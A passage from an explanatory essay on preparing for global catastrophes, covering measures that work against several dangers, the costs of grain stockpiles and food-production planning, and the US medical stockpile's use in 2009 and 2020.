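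Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is good enough and more research where it isn't. This is sensible because research that shows a remedy won't work can save more money than it costs. For supervolcanoes, they found only highly speculative ideas for preventing an eruption.

### Measures that work against several dangers

Detecting a new virus quickly helps whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or a terrorist. Disease surveillance therefore reduces the risk from biological terrorism even if nobody knows how likely such an attack is, though it does nothing against bombs or nerve gas.

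British planners apply the same principle more widely. The UK government says they prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services, and keep national stockpiles and expert response teams that could help in any of them. Hospitals with spare beds and blood supplies can treat people after a bombing, an earthquake or a battle.

Food is the main shared defence against supereruptions, large asteroid impacts and nuclear war. The simplest measure is to store more grain. At half a kilogram per person per day, a year's supply for 8.2 billion people would be about 1.5 billion tonnes, which at $250 a tonne would cost about $375 billion, excluding storage. Buying it quickly would also raise prices for people who are hungry now.

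Planning is much cheaper. Governments could agree in advance not to ban food exports, decide how to redirect animal feed to people, and test crops that grow in cool weather. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce (2016) studied plans for producing food from other sources, such as stored plant matter, if 10% of the world's harvest failed. They estimated that planning, research and development would cost at most $400 per life saved.

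That result depends on their assumption that such a failure has about a 1% chance each year and would kill about 500 million people. That implies 5 million expected deaths a year, twice the average for pandemics in Madhav and colleagues' simulation. This figure is probably much too high, since people could replace a 10% shortfall by feeding less grain to animals. But if the true toll were a hundred times smaller and the plans saved the same share of the victims, saving each life would cost at most $40,000, still less than the estimates above for pandemic defences and the asteroid telescope.

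Studies of one danger at a time tend to undervalue measures that also protect against other dangers, because they leave out those benefits. Such measures also make the budgets for different dangers overlap. The United States set up its medical stockpile in 1999 largely because of fears of chemical and biological terrorism, then used it against influenza in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020. But a stockpile works only if governments keep paying for it. Officials gave out about 85 million respirator masks from the American stockpile in 2009 and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.
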